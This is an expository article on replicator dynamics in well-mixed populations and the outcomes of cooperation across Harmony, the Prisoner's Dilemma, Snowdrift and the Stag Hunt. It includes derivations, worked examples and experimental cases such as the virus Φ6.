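# Replicator Dynamics in Well-Mixed Populations as the Baseline for Cooperation in Symmetric 2x2 Games

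## The four games and the replicator equation

Evolutionary game theory is the study of how behaviours spread or die out in a population when the success of each behaviour depends on how common the others are. The replicator equation, its earliest and still standard model of change over time, describes how fast the mix of behaviours shifts as more successful behaviours become more common. Biologists use it for inherited traits, and social scientists for habits that people copy from one another.

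Explaining cooperation is a long-standing problem in the subject. Individuals who accept help and give none should outcompete those who help others to their own disadvantage, yet cooperation occurs in everything from cells to human societies. Researchers usually start with a well-mixed population, a very large one in which every individual is equally likely to meet every other, and ask how much cooperation survives under the replicator equation. They then add something, such as a network of fixed neighbours, and see how much the result changes.

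Most of this work concerns symmetric 2×2 games, the smallest games in which players' interests can clash. Two players each choose between two options, and the payoffs are the same in either role. The payoffs can be any numbers, so there are infinitely many such games, but only a few outcomes are possible in a well-mixed population.

### Temptation and risk

Two people meet. Each decides, without knowing what the other will do, whether to cooperate (C) or to defect (D). Two cooperators each receive R, and two defectors each receive P. If one cooperates and the other defects, the cooperator receives S and the defector receives T. The letters stand for reward, punishment, sucker's payoff and temptation. The usual convention sets R = 1 and P = 0, which leaves S and T free:

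| Payoff to a player who | if the other cooperates | if the other defects |
|---|---|---|
| cooperates | R = 1 | S |
| defects | T | P = 0 |

In the evolutionary version, individuals do not deliberate. Each one always plays the same strategy, so "cooperator" and "defector" are types of individual. The payoff represents reproductive success, or success that others notice and copy.

Two cooperators each earn 1, more than the 0 that two defectors each earn. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2008) point out in *Effect of spatial structure on the evolution of cooperation* that two tensions can still undermine mutual cooperation. If T is above 1, there is a temptation to defect, because a player whose partner is certain to cooperate earns more by defecting. If S is below 0, there is a risk in cooperating, because a cooperator who meets a defector earns less than if both had defected. Either tension can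 exist without the other, so there are four combinations, each with its own name.

- Harmony (S above 0, T below 1) has neither tension. Cooperating is the better choice whatever the partner does.
- The Stag Hunt (S below 0, T below 1) has the risk alone. Two hunters can catch a stag only together, while either can catch a hare alone, so a hunter who waits for the stag with an unreliable partner goes home with nothing.
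- The Snowdrift game (S above 0, T above 1), also known as Chicken or Hawk-Dove, has the temptation alone. Two drivers are stuck at a snowdrift. Each would like the other to do the shovelling, but would sooner shovel alone than stay stuck.
- The Prisoner's Dilemma (S below 0, T above 1) has both. Two arrested suspects each do better by incriminating the other, whatever the other does, and both would be better off if neither did.

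Roca and colleagues plot the games on the S-T plane, with T on the horizontal axis and S on the vertical. The region with T from 0 to 2 and S from −1 to 1 consists of four unit squares, one for each game: Harmony at the upper left, Snowdrift at the upper right, the Stag Hunt at the lower left and the Prisoner's Dilemma at the lower right.

### Deriving the equation

The derivation that Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, gave starts from plain exponential growth. Every individual keeps one strategy for life and its offspring inherit it. Let n_C be the number of cooperators and n_D the number of defectors, and let f_C and f_D be their average payoffs. Each type grows at a rate equal to its average payoff:

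dn_C/dt = f_C n_C and dn_D/dt = f_D n_D

Write x for the share of cooperators, n_C/(n_C + n_D). The population as a whole then grows at the average rate, which is x f_C + (1 − x) f_D. The growth rate of a fraction is the growth rate of its top minus the growth rate of its bottom, so x grows at the rate

f_C − [x f_C + (1 − x) f_D] = (1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

Multiplying by x turns this growth rate into the change in x itself:

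dx/dt = x(1 − x)(f_C − f_D)

This is the replicator equation for two strategies. The population's size and any growth common to all individuals have dropped out, so the total may grow or shrink without affecting the shares.

The sign of the payoff difference determines the direction of change, so the share of cooperators rises when they earn more than defectors. The factor x(1 − x) is never negative and affects only the speed of change. It is largest when the population is evenly split and zero when everyone plays the same strategy, because a strategy that nobody plays cannot be passed on. A population of only cooperators therefore stays that way under the equation even in a Prisoner's Dilemma, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evolutionary Game Theory* (2002) points out. A strategy that is present at the start also never vanishes in finite time, so "full defection" is strictly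 the limit that the population approaches as cooperators grow rarer.

Taylor and Jonker did not tie the equation to biological reproduction. Individuals who tend to switch to successful strategies can produce the same shift towards strategies with higher payoffs, and one particular imitation rule reproduces the equation in a finite population. The continuous form assumes that generations overlap. Taylor and Jonker also gave a version with separate generations, in which a population can overshoot a mixture where the continuous equation would settle.

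### Why R = 1 and P = 0 loses nothing

With general payoffs, a cooperator earns xR + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT + (1 − x)P. The difference is

f_C − f_D = x(R − T) + (1 − x)(S − P)

The four payoffs enter the replicator equation only through R − T and S − P, so adding the same number to both payoffs in one column of the table does not change the dynamics. Requejo-Martínez (2013), in *Evolutionary game theory and the tower of Babel of cooperation*, proves this for any number of strategies.

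So subtract P from all four payoffs. The payoff for mutual defection becomes 0, and the dynamics stay exactly as they were. Now divide everything by R − P. If R exceeds P this is a positive number, so the payoff difference keeps its sign everywhere and only its size changes. The population passes through the same states in the same order and reaches the same end, and the clock runs at a different speed. The payoff for mutual cooperation is now 1, and the other two payoffs have become

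S′ = (S − P)/(R − P) and T′ = (T − P)/(R − P)

A common textbook Prisoner's Dilemma has R = 3, S = 0, T = 5 and P = 1. Subtracting 1 from each payoff and dividing by 2 gives S = −0.5 and T = 2, so the game lies on the right-hand edge of the Prisoner's Dilemma square.

The condition that R exceeds P excludes only the exact tie R = P, because if mutual defection had the higher payoff, one could swap the names of the two strategies. The normalisation matters more in some other models of change. Roca and colleagues note that under the Moran rule, in which individuals adopt strategies in proportion to payoff, shifting all payoffs changes the strength of selection.

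In any Prisoner's Dilemma with R = 1 and P = 0, adding 10 to both payoffs in the column "if the other defects" leaves the replicator equation unchanged. Two defectors now earn 10 each and two cooperators still earn 1, so universal defection goes from worse than universal cooperation to far better. The equation therefore determines which strategy wins, but not whether the population ends up with a high or low average payoff.

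### Two signs decide the outcome

With R = 1 and P = 0, a cooperator earns x + (1 − x)S on average and a defector earns xT. Call the difference the payoff advantage of cooperators, g(x):

g(x) = x + (1 − x)S − xT = S + x(1 − S − T)

The replicator equation becomes dx/dt = x(1 − x)g(x). The function g(x) is linear in x, so its endpoint values, g(0) = S and g(1) = 1 − T, determine it completely.

S is the growth rate of cooperators when they are rare in a population of defectors, so its sign determines whether a few cooperators can spread. Likewise, T − 1 is the growth rate of defectors when they are rare among cooperators, and its sign determines whether a few defectors can spread. The risk and temptation of the two-person game therefore determine whether each strategy can invade a population of the other.

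If g is positive at both ends, a straight line between them is positive throughout, and cooperators gain ground from any mixed start. If it is negative at both ends, they lose ground from any mixed start. If the signs differ, the line crosses zero exactly once, at a share where cooperators and defectors earn the same. Setting g(x) = 0 and solving for x gives this share, the mixed equilibrium:

x_e = S/(S + T − 1)

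The formula gives a number between 0 and 1 only when S and T − 1 are both positive (Snowdrift) or both negative (the Stag Hunt). In the other two games no such mixture exists, because the formula gives a number below 0 or above 1, or is undefined when S + T = 1.

The slope of g, which is 1 − S − T, determines whether the population settles at x_e or moves away from it. In Snowdrift, S is above 0 and T is above 1, so the slope is negative. Cooperators earn less than defectors when their share is slightly above x_e and more when it is slightly below, so the share returns to x_e and the mixture is stable. In the Stag Hunt, S is below 0 and T is below 1, so the slope is positive. Cooperators earn more than defectors above x_e and less below it, so any small deviation grows and the mixture is unstable.

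Full defection (x = 0) is stable if S is below 0, and full cooperation (x = 1) is stable if T is below 1. The signs of S and T − 1 therefore give four cases, and *2×2 games* (Hauert, 2003) lists the same four using the same two signs.

| Game | Signs | Payoff order | Stable rest points | Unstable rest points | Final state from a mixed start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | S > 0, T < 1 | R > T > S > P or R > S > T > P | x = 1 | x = 0 | Full cooperation |
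| Prisoner's Dilemma | S < 0, T > 1 | T > R > P > S | x = 0 | x = 1 | Full defection |
| Snowdrift | S > 0, T > 1 | T > R > S > P | x_e | x = 0 and x = 1 | The mixture x_e |
| Stag Hunt | S < 0, T < 1 | R > T > P > S | x = 0 and x = 1 | x_e | Full cooperation if the starting share is above x_e, full defection if it is below |

Each game has the payoff order of its unit square. If both strategies are present at the start, the starting share of cooperators affects the final outcome only in the Stag Hunt.

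Each border between two squares behaves like one of them. On the edge between the Prisoner's Dilemma and Snowdrift, where S = 0 and T > 1, g(x) = x(1 − T). This is negative for every x above 0, so defectors take over as they do in a full Prisoner's Dilemma. Martin Nowak and Robert May used this edge for their 1992 model of cooperation on a lattice. The function g is zero for every x only at the point S = 0, T = 1, where any share of cooperators stays constant.

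### Nash equilibrium and evolutionary stability

Game theory used the Nash equilibrium to predict the outcome of a game long before the replicator equation was written down. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices, one for each player, from which no player can gain by changing alone. In a symmetric game, a strategy played by both players is a Nash equilibrium if it is a best reply to itself. This holds for cooperation if T is at most 1, and for defection if S is at most 0. Players may also randomise. In Snowdrift and the Stag Hunt, if one player cooperates with probability x_e, the other earns the same from either choice and has no reason to change, so x_e is also a Nash equilibrium.

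Hofbauer and Sigmund (2003), in *Evolutionary Game Dynamics*, relate these equilibria to the rest points of the replicator equation through a set of results known as the folk theorem of evolutionary game theory. Every Nash equilibrium is a rest point. Every stable rest point is a Nash equilibrium, and so is any rest point that a population approaches from a start with all strategies present. If a Nash equilibrium is strict, meaning that anyone who deviates does strictly worse, it attracts every population that starts close enough to it. So individuals who only reproduce or copy, without foresight, can reach the same equilibrium as perfectly rational players. Not all the converses hold, since full cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma is a rest point but not a Nash equilibrium, and x_e in the Stag Hunt is a Nash equilibrium but a population moves away from it after any small disturbance.

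Biologists wanted something stronger, a strategy that a few mutants cannot displace. A strategy X is evolutionarily stable if it satisfies two conditions. No other strategy does better against X than X does against itself. And if some other strategy Y does equally well against X, then X does better against Y than Y does against itself. The second condition matters in a game where two cooperators earn 2 and every other pairing pays 1, an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy that normalises to S = 0 and T = 0. Universal defection is a Nash equilibrium there, because a lone cooperator earns exactly what the defectors earn. But it fails the second condition, because once two cooperators meet, they earn more than anyone else and cooperation spreads.

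The same test separates the two mixed equilibria. An individual who cooperates with probability q, in a population that cooperates at rate p, earns f_D + q g(p), where f_D is a defector's average payoff in that population. Someone who cooperates with probability x_e therefore out-earns the rest of that population by

(x_e − p) g(p)

In Snowdrift, g(p) is positive when p is below x_e and negative when it is above, so the product is positive for every p other than x_e and the mixture passes the test. In the Stag Hunt both signs flip, so the product is negative for every such p and the mixture fails.

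Taylor and Jonker observe that this agreement holds for all two-strategy games, where evolutionary stability and strict stability under the replicator equation are equivalent. With three strategies the two can differ, and the paper gives an example in which the population returns to a mixture that is not evolutionarily stable. Games in the S-T plane have only two strategies, so both concepts give the same answer there.

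### Twelve classes, three kinds of dynamics

Symmetric 2×2 games can be divided into more than four classes. In 1966 Anatol Rapoport and Melvin Guyer classified 2×2 games by the order of their payoffs alone. Four different payoffs can be ranked in 24 ways, and swapping the names of the two strategies pairs up the rankings, which leaves 12 classes of symmetric game. *Equilibrium-Invariant Embedding, Metric Space, and Fundamental Set of 2×2 Normal-Form Games* (2023) gives a count of 78 when asymmetric games are included. *Amplitude death in coupled replicator map lattice* (2021) maps the 12 symmetric classes as regions of the S-T plane bounded by the lines S = 0, S = 1, T = 0, T = 1 and S = T.

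Only two of the five lines, S = 0 and T = 1, matter for the replicator equation, because crossing either one changes the sign of g at one end, while crossing any of the others changes neither sign. Roca, Cuesta and Sánchez (2009), in *Evolutionary game theory*, therefore sort the 12 classes into three groups. In six classes, one strategy is better whatever the partner does, and it takes over. Three classes have two stable ends with an unstable mixture between them, as in the Stag Hunt. The remaining three have a stable mixture, as in Snowdrift.

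Five of the six classes in this group have S above 0 and T below 1 and lead to full cooperation. The sixth, the Prisoner's Dilemma, leads to full defection. This imbalance is partly an effect of the labelling, since "cooperate" is by convention the strategy with the better mutual payoff. Even so, the Prisoner's Dilemma is only one of the 12 classes, though it has received most of the attention.

Several classes of games fall outside the four unit squares. One is T > S > R > P, where a cooperator and a defector each earn more when they meet than two cooperators would. It has the same dynamics as Snowdrift and lies directly above the Snowdrift square in the S-T plane.

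### Origins

R. A. Fisher used an argument of this type in 1930, before the theory existed, to explain why most species have about as many males as females, by noting that the rarer sex leaves more descendants. John Maynard Smith and George Price's 1973 paper on why animals so often fight with restraint, "The Logic of Animal Conflict", made the approach popular and brought the evolutionarily stable strategy into wide use. Their test of stability did not describe how a population changes when it is not at equilibrium. Taylor and Jonker supplied a description in 1978, remarking that they knew of no earlier systematic attempt. Peter Schuster and Karl Sigmund gave the equation its present name in 1983. It had already appeared in population genetics and in the study of chemical networks, as Hofbauer and Sigmund acknowledge, and Nash had sketched a population interpretation of his equilibrium in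 an unpublished part of his thesis.

According to *Reconciling ecology and evolutionary game theory* (Tarnita and Traulsen, 2025), the field now takes its default expectations and much of its vocabulary from the replicator equation.

### What the equation assumes

The 2009 review by Roca and colleagues lists four assumptions behind the derivation. A fifth is easy to miss because it is part of the definition of "fitness" in the equation.

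1. The population is infinitely large. This lets x change smoothly and makes the average payoff a safe stand-in for what individuals actually earn. In a finite population chance also plays a part, and it can carry a strategy to extinction against the odds.

2. Individuals meet at random, or everyone plays everyone. Each cooperator then faces the same mix of partners as each defector. The assumption breaks down if people interact only with their neighbours, and also if there are so few games between generations that many individuals never play at all.

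3. There is no mutation. Strategies gain or lose share only through reproduction or copying, which is why a missing strategy stays missing. Roca and colleagues regard this as the least troublesome of the four, because adding mutation gives a known extension, the replicator-mutator equation.

4. Change is linear in the payoff difference. Doubling the advantage of cooperators doubles the speed at which they spread. Roca and colleagues call this the core of the definition, and it excludes, for example, individuals who always copy whoever earned the most, however small the gap.

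5. Differences in fitness come from the game alone. A growth rate that cooperators and defectors share cancels out of the derivation. If one type also reproduces faster for some unrelated reason, the extra growth is added to g(x) at every share of cooperators, and a large enough addition changes the signs of g at the two ends.

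## Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma: the same end from every start

In Harmony and in the Prisoner's Dilemma, the payoff advantage g(x) has the same sign at every share of cooperators x, so the population can move in only one direction in each game. A phase line shows this with arrows that give the direction of change between x = 0 and x = 1. A filled dot marks a stable rest point, and an open dot marks an unstable one.

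| Game | x = 0 | Every share in between | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmony | ○ | → → → | ● |
| Prisoner's Dilemma | ● | ← ← ← | ○ |

Each line is the mirror image of the other. In both games the starting share affects only how long the change takes.

### One calculation with two signs

Suppose a cooperator adds an amount a to its own payoff and b to its partner's, whatever the partner does, while a defector adds nothing to either. Two cooperators earn a + b each, and two defectors earn nothing. When a cooperator meets a defector, the cooperator earns a and the defector earns b.

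In a well-mixed population everyone receives the same average help from others, xb, so this part cancels when one compares the two types. Only the effect of cooperators on themselves remains:

g(x) = a

Measuring payoffs in units of a + b gives S = a and T = b, so every game with additive payoffs lies on the line S + T = 1. The line runs from the upper left corner of the S-T plane to the lower right, and passes directly from the Harmony square into the Prisoner's Dilemma square at S = 0, T = 1, where a is zero. Requejo-Martínez shows that pairwise games with additive payoffs always belong to one of these two types. The game is Harmony if cooperating raises the cooperator's own payoff and a Prisoner's Dilemma if it lowers it.

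Each cooperator adds a + b = 1 to the population's total earnings in every game it plays, so the population's average payoff equals x, the share of cooperators, in both Harmony and the Prisoner's Dilemma.

### Harmony: earning less than one's partner

When S = 0.25 and T = 0.75, a defector earns three times as much as a cooperator when the two meet, yet cooperators take over from any mixed start. The defector earns more in that meeting because its partner cooperates, while the cooperator's partner defects. Against the same partner, a cooperator earns more than a defector would, 1 instead of 0.75 if the partner cooperates and 0.25 instead of 0 if the partner defects. In a well-mixed population both types face the same mix of partners, so cooperators earn more on average and grow faster.

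In a population split evenly between the two types, a cooperator earns 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625 on average, and a defector earns 0.5 × 0.75 = 0.375. If only one individual in ten cooperates, the averages are 0.325 and 0.075. Cooperators earn 0.25 more in both cases. *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods* (2014) notes that, in general, the payoffs from games between opposite types do not determine the outcome in a well-mixed population, because individuals also play against their own type. However, defectors can win some Harmony games if individuals play only a few games between generations.

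Biologists call this kind of cooperation by-product mutualism, in which an individual acts to its own advantage and others benefit as a side effect. Bacteria may be an example, since many shed small membrane vesicles that can protect neighbouring cells as well as the cell that made them. According to *Socio-evolutionary role of bacterial membrane vesicles in cooperation and competition*, the first question is whether a cell's vesicles help it more than making them slows its growth. If they do, the behaviour is mutually beneficial. If they don't, cells that shed fewer vesicles grow faster while still being protected, and the shared defence may collapse. The same behaviour can therefore belong to either Harmony or the Prisoner's Dilemma, depending on the sign of a.

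Changing conditions can also move a single pair of competitors from one game to the other. *Evolution and stability of altruist strategies in microbial games* (2010) models two microbial types, with two parameters determining whether their game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, Harmony, Snowdrift or a coordination game like the Stag Hunt. The paper compares the replicator equation with simulations of a well-mixed population of 16,384 individuals, starting from equal numbers of each type. The simulations, run 50 times for each of 441 parameter combinations, reproduced the theoretical outcomes.

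### The donation game

The simplest Prisoner's Dilemma is the donation game, in which a cooperator gives up an amount c to give its partner a larger benefit b. With b = 3 and c = 1, two cooperators earn 2 each, a cooperator earns −1 against a defector, the defector earns 3, and two defectors earn nothing. Dividing these payoffs by 2 gives S = −0.5 and T = 1.5.

Defection is the better choice against either kind of partner, because b exceeds b − c and 0 exceeds −c. *Stochastic evolutionary game dynamics* (2008) describes the Prisoner's Dilemma as the most stringent form of social dilemma for this reason. Cooperators are at the same disadvantage however common they are. In the example g(x) is always −0.5, so

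dx/dt = −0.5 x(1 − x)

The solution is easiest to find from the ratio of cooperators to defectors, x/(1 − x). The growth rates of the two types always differ by 0.5 in favour of defectors, so the ratio decays exponentially:

x/(1 − x) = [x0/(1 − x0)] e^(−t/2)

Solving for x gives a logistic curve, the S-shaped curve that also describes growth towards a ceiling, but running downwards:

x(t) = 1/(1 + [(1 − x0)/x0] e^(t/2))

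The ratio of cooperators to defectors is 99 when 99% of the population cooperates and 1/99 when 1% does, so it must shrink by a factor of 99 × 99 = 9,801 to get from the first to the second. The natural logarithm of 9,801 is 9.19. Dividing this by the cooperators' payoff disadvantage of 0.5 gives about 18.4 time units, where one unit is the time in which a type with an average payoff of 1 multiplies by e, about 2.7. With the original payoffs of 3 and 1, the disadvantage is 1 and the fall takes 9.2 units.

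Starting with fewer defectors delays the decline of cooperation only a little. If one individual in a million is initially a defector, cooperators fall to 1% of the population in about 37 time units, only twice as long as when one in a hundred is. Each tenfold cut in the initial number of defectors adds just 4.6 units.

The Harmony example has the same solution with +0.25 in place of −0.5. Cooperators rise from 1% to 99% in 36.8 time units, twice as long as their fall takes in the donation game, because their advantage here is half as large as their disadvantage there.

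Outside the line S + T = 1, g(x) varies with x, and the curve is no longer an exact logistic. In the textbook Prisoner's Dilemma with S = −0.5 and T = 2, for example, g(x) = −0.5 − 0.5x, so defectors have about twice the advantage when nearly everyone cooperates as when nearly everyone defects. Cooperation still dies out, taking 5.0 units of time to fall from 99% to 50% and another 8.1 to reach 1%.

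### Why the average payoff falls

In the donation game, the population becomes poorer from start to finish. The table follows the example from 99% cooperators.

| Time | Share of cooperators, and average payoff of the population | Cooperator's payoff | Defector's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.49 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.90 | 1.40 |
| 8 | 0.64 | 0.47 | 0.97 |
| 12 | 0.20 | −0.20 | 0.30 |
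| 16 | 0.03 | −0.45 | 0.05 |

Defectors earn 0.5 more than cooperators in every row, and both types earn less in each row than in the row before. An individual that switches from cooperating to defecting gains 0.5, but its partners lose 1.5 in total. This loss falls on cooperators and defectors alike, so it doesn't affect which type grows faster. By the end, a defector earns almost nothing, whereas a cooperator in the original population earned 0.99.

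This result does not contradict R. A. Fisher's theorem that natural selection never lowers a population's mean fitness and raises it in proportion to the variation in fitness. As Roca and colleagues explain, the theorem applies to models in which a type's fitness does not depend on what other types are present, but in a game it does.

Two effects change the average payoff. If each type's payoff stayed fixed, the spread of the type with the higher payoff would raise the average at a rate equal to the variance in payoff, which is 0.25 x(1 − x) in this example. This is Fisher's effect, and it is always positive. But the loss of cooperators lowers everyone's payoff at 1.5 times the rate at which cooperators disappear, or 0.75 x(1 − x). Together the effects change the average at a rate of −0.5 x(1 − x), so it falls at every moment. In the Harmony example both effects are positive, and the average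 rises from near 0 to near 1.

In every game in the Prisoner's Dilemma unit square, the average payoff falls steadily as defectors spread, because S + T lies between 0 and 2. If T is so large that S + T exceeds 2, a cooperator and a defector together earn more than two cooperators, so the average first rises as defectors spread, then falls.

### A Prisoner's Dilemma in a virus

The payoffs of a real Prisoner's Dilemma are difficult to measure, because this requires knowing how well each type does with its own kind and with the other. Paul Turner and Lin Chao measured them in 1999 for Φ6, a virus that infects the bacterium *Pseudomonas phaseolicola*. Several of these viruses can enter the same cell, where they share the proteins that any of them produce. A virus that makes plenty of shared proteins is in effect a cooperator, while one that makes less and takes a larger share for its own offspring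 is a defector.

Turner and Chao originally wanted to know whether gene exchange speeds up adaptation in the virus Φ6, which carries its genes on three separate segments. Viruses in the same cell can exchange these segments. Turner and Chao kept three populations at five viruses per bacterial cell and three at 0.002 per cell for 250 virus generations (Singhal, Balitactac and colleagues, 2024, *Experimental Evolution Studies in Φ6 Cystovirus*). If viruses land on cells at random, fewer than one in a hundred is alone in its cell at the higher density, and nearly all are alone at the lower one. The high-density populations became better at growing in shared cells but did poorly when each virus had a cell to itself. Gene exchange did not explain this, and Turner and Chao turned to game theory.

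They mixed ΦH2, a virus that had evolved in a crowded population, with its ancestor at five starting proportions from 10% to 90%, again with five viruses per cell. They could count the two types before and after because a genetic marker changed the look of the spots that the viruses leave on a layer of bacteria. The fitness of ΦH2 relative to the ancestor fell as ΦH2 became more common but stayed above 1 at every proportion. A second evolved virus, tested at seven proportions, gave nearly the same result.

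The payoffs come from the two ends of this line, with the ancestor's fitness among its own kind set to 1. When ΦH2 is very rare, it shares cells almost entirely with ancestors, so its fitness there, 1.99, is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator. When ΦH2 is very common, both types share cells mainly with ΦH2, and the line gives a ratio of 1.28 between the fitness of ΦH2 and that of the ancestor. To separate the two values, Turner and Chao let each type infect its own batch of cells and mixed the batches only afterwards, so every cell held a single type. ΦH2 had a fitness of 0.83 among its own kind, with a standard error of 0.05, and dividing by 1.28 gives 0.65 for the ancestor among ΦH2.

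| Fitness of | sharing cells with the ancestor | sharing cells with ΦH2 |
|---|---|---|
| The ancestor (cooperator) | 1 | 0.65 |
| ΦH2 (defector) | 1.99 | 0.83 |

Both comparisons that matter for the replicator equation favour ΦH2 (1.99 > 1 and 0.83 > 0.65), so the equation predicts that ΦH2 takes over from any mixed start. In Taylor and Jonker's version with separate generations, if ΦH2 starts at 1% and these fitnesses apply in each round of growth, it reaches half of the population in 7 rounds and passes 99% after another 14. The second stage is slower because the advantage of ΦH2 shrinks as the phage it exploits becomes rare.

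The figure of 0.83 distinguishes the Prisoner's Dilemma from Harmony. If ΦH2 were simply a superior virus, it would also win, but the game would be Harmony with ΦH2 as the cooperator. Because a population of ΦH2 is 17% less fit than a population of ancestors, its victory is the Prisoner's Dilemma outcome. Dennehy and Turner (2004), in *Reduced fecundity is the cost of cheating in RNA virus ϕ6*, later traced this loss to cells that contain only the evolved virus, which release significantly fewer new viruses than cells that contain only the ancestor. How ΦH2 gains its advantage in mixed cells is still uncertain. Singhal and colleagues consider it possible that the virus packs its own genes into new virus shells ahead of its rivals', and they mention preliminary evidence that one of its three genome segments accounts for its poor performance on its own.

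This reading is weak in assuming that viruses play in pairs, because at five viruses per cell each one usually has several partners at once. *Collective action in an RNA virus* (2008) fits Turner and Chao's data with a model of collective action instead of the pairwise, all-or-nothing choices of the Prisoner's Dilemma. The measured matrix also gives some reason to doubt the assumption. Read as a game between two viruses, it implies that a mixed pair has a combined fitness of 2.64, more than the 2 of two ancestors, and that the population's average fitness would climb to about 1.13 before dropping to 0.83 as ΦH2 spreads. A more natural reading is that a rare ΦH2 takes a little from each of several ancestors in its cell. The prediction that ΦH2 wins does not depend on pairwise play, since Turner and Chao measured its advantage directly across the range of proportions.

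The outcome does not hold for every strain of the virus. In *Escape from Prisoner's Dilemma in RNA phage Phi6* (2003), Turner and Chao let the ancestor evolve under strictly clonal conditions, so that viruses did not share cells with unrelated ones and cooperation had a chance to improve. They then competed the evolved cooperators with their selfish counterparts. This time the payoffs implied a stable mixture of the two. S had risen from below 0 to above it, which made the game Snowdrift. Evolution had changed the payoffs, which the replicator equation treats as fixed.

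### Treating different opponents differently

Defection wins in a well-mixed Prisoner's Dilemma only if each individual behaves the same way towards everyone. Alexandre Morozov and Alexander Feigel drop this assumption in *Emergence of cooperation due to opponent-specific responses in Prisoner's Dilemma* (2026). They argue that high levels of cooperation can evolve without kinship, spatial structure or explicit arrangements to return favours, if an individual's willingness to cooperate varies with the opponent. Morozov described the model in Nautilus' *Does Cooperation Beat Cheating After All?* (2026). Two cooperators each earn 10, a cooperator who meets a defector loses 10, the defector gains 20, and two defectors earn nothing. This donation game, with a benefit of 20 and a cost of 10, normalises to S = −1 and T = 2, the lower right corner of the Prisoner's Dilemma square. In the standard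 version, where each individual has one probability of cooperating with everyone, Morozov's simulations collapse into defection within about 500 generations.

The payoffs of each meeting are still those of a two-choice Prisoner's Dilemma, but the population no longer consists of two strategies. A strategy is now a list of probabilities, one for each kind of opponent, and a single share of cooperators cannot describe the population. Let p_ij be the probability that type i cooperates with type j, and x_j the share of type j. The average payoff of type i is then

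Σ_j x_j (b p_ji − c p_ij)

The first term is the help that type i receives, and the second is the cost of the help it gives. If every type treats all opponents alike, everyone receives the same help, so the first term cancels when payoffs are compared and the type that gives least has the highest payoff. Giving more is then a constant disadvantage, as in the donation game. If opponents distinguish between types, some types receive more help than others, and giving more no longer guarantees a lower payoff.

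For example, suppose one type cooperates only with its own kind and a second type never cooperates. With Morozov and Feigel's payoffs, members of the first type earn 10 from each other and nothing from the second type, whose members earn nothing from anyone. The first type therefore spreads from any starting share. But if a mutant appears that never cooperates and that others mistake for a member of the first type, it earns 20 from every meeting with a true member, while true members earn 10 from each other. The mutants and the true members then play an ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma.

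The result depends on how reliably individuals recognise each other, and Morozov and Feigel state that recognition must be consistent over multiple encounters. Morozov told Nautilus that individuals might try to deceive opponents by hiding their recognisable features, and left this for future research. In a very large well-mixed population, two particular individuals almost never meet twice, so individuals would have to recognise kinds of opponent, for instance by smell or appearance. Turnover also hinders strategies that rely on meeting the same opponent again. According to *Evolutionary game theory using agent-based methods*, this is why populations that replace many of their members in each generation tend to favour defection.

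The evidence so far consists of mathematical models and simulations. According to a statement from Rutgers, Morozov's university, these include populations of neural networks that play repeated games. Cooperation often emerges, but not always. *Cooperation Beats Selfishness More Often Than Scientists Thought* (Steigman, 2026) describes two populations simulated over 2,000 generations, one of which tips into almost complete cooperation and stays there while the other collapses into selfishness. Over longer periods, Morozov reports a cycle in which one group becomes dominant and the population stays stable until a new mutant outcompetes that group and another takes its place. If members of the dominant group do not cooperate with each other, the population eventually collapses.

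Wardil and da Silva (2010), in *Distinguishing the opponents in the prisoner dilemma in well-mixed populations*, also let individuals use different strategies against different opponents. Individuals imitate successful strategies and replace one of their worst interactions with the new one. Once two individuals cooperate with each other, they never stop, so the initial level of mutual cooperation sets a minimum for cooperation overall. Cooperation comes to dominate when all individuals update at the same time, but when they update one at a time, only the cooperation that grew out of the initial cooperative pairs survives. Unlike in the ordinary Prisoner's Dilemma, the starting state affects the final outcome.

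## Snowdrift: a stable mixture of cooperators and defectors

In Snowdrift, unlike in the Prisoner's Dilemma, a few cooperators can spread among defectors. A few defectors can still spread among cooperators too, so the population moves towards the mixture x_e from both sides:

| x = 0 | Shares below x_e | x_e | Shares above x_e | x = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ○ | → → → | ● | ← ← ← | ○ |

### Two drivers and one road

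A snowdrift blocks the road between two drivers on their way home. Getting home is worth b to each of them. A driver who clears the road alone loses c in labour, which is less than b. If both shovel, each loses c/2. If only one shovels, both still get home, and the other driver loses nothing. If neither shovels, neither gets home. Hauert, in *Evolutionary Dynamics*, credits the story to Robert Sugden (1986).

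| Payoff to a driver who | if the other shovels | if the other stays in the car |
|---|---|---|
| shovels | b − c/2 | b − c |
| stays in the car | b | 0 |

Shovelling raises a driver's own payoff by b − c if the other stays in the car, and lowers it by c/2 if the other is already at work. The best choice is always the opposite of the partner's. (This is one reason why lattices, on which neighbours tend to become alike, often hold fewer cooperators in this game than a well-mixed population does.)

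In a population with a share x of shovellers, the average payoffs are

f_C = x(b − c/2) + (1 − x)(b − c) = b − c + xc/2

f_D = xb

They are equal when b − c = x(b − c/2), so the mixed equilibrium is

x_e = (b − c)/(b − c/2) = 1 − c/(2b − c)

With b = 3, the equilibrium share of cooperators is 0.8 if the labour cost c is 1, 0.5 if it is 2 and 0.29 if it is 2.5. The share reaches zero at c = 3, where the cost to a lone shoveller equals the benefit of getting home. Between c = b and c = 2b the game is a Prisoner's Dilemma, and above c = 2b two drivers who shovel end up worse off than two who stay put.

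Dividing all payoffs by b − c/2 gives S = 1 − r and T = 1 + r, where r = c/(2b − c). Every cost-benefit Snowdrift therefore lies on the line S + T = 2, the diagonal of the Snowdrift square from upper left to lower right. Using r alone makes results easy to plot but covers only this diagonal. On it, the equilibrium share of cooperators equals S.

### The return to the mixture

For b = 3 and c = 2 the payoffs are R = 2, S = 1, T = 3 and P = 0, which normalise to S = 0.5 and T = 1.5. The payoff advantage of cooperators is g(x) = 0.5 − x, and the replicator equation becomes

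dx/dt = x(1 − x)(0.5 − x)

Write u for the deviation x − 0.5. Near the equilibrium x(1 − x) is about 0.25, so du/dt is about −0.25u. Small deviations shrink at a rate of 0.25 and halve every 2.8 time units. For any Snowdrift game the rate is x_e(1 − x_e) times the steepness of g, which comes to

S(T − 1)/(S + T − 1)

The mixture recovers from a disturbance at a rate that tends to zero as S approaches 0, the border with the Prisoner's Dilemma, or as T approaches 1, the border with Harmony.

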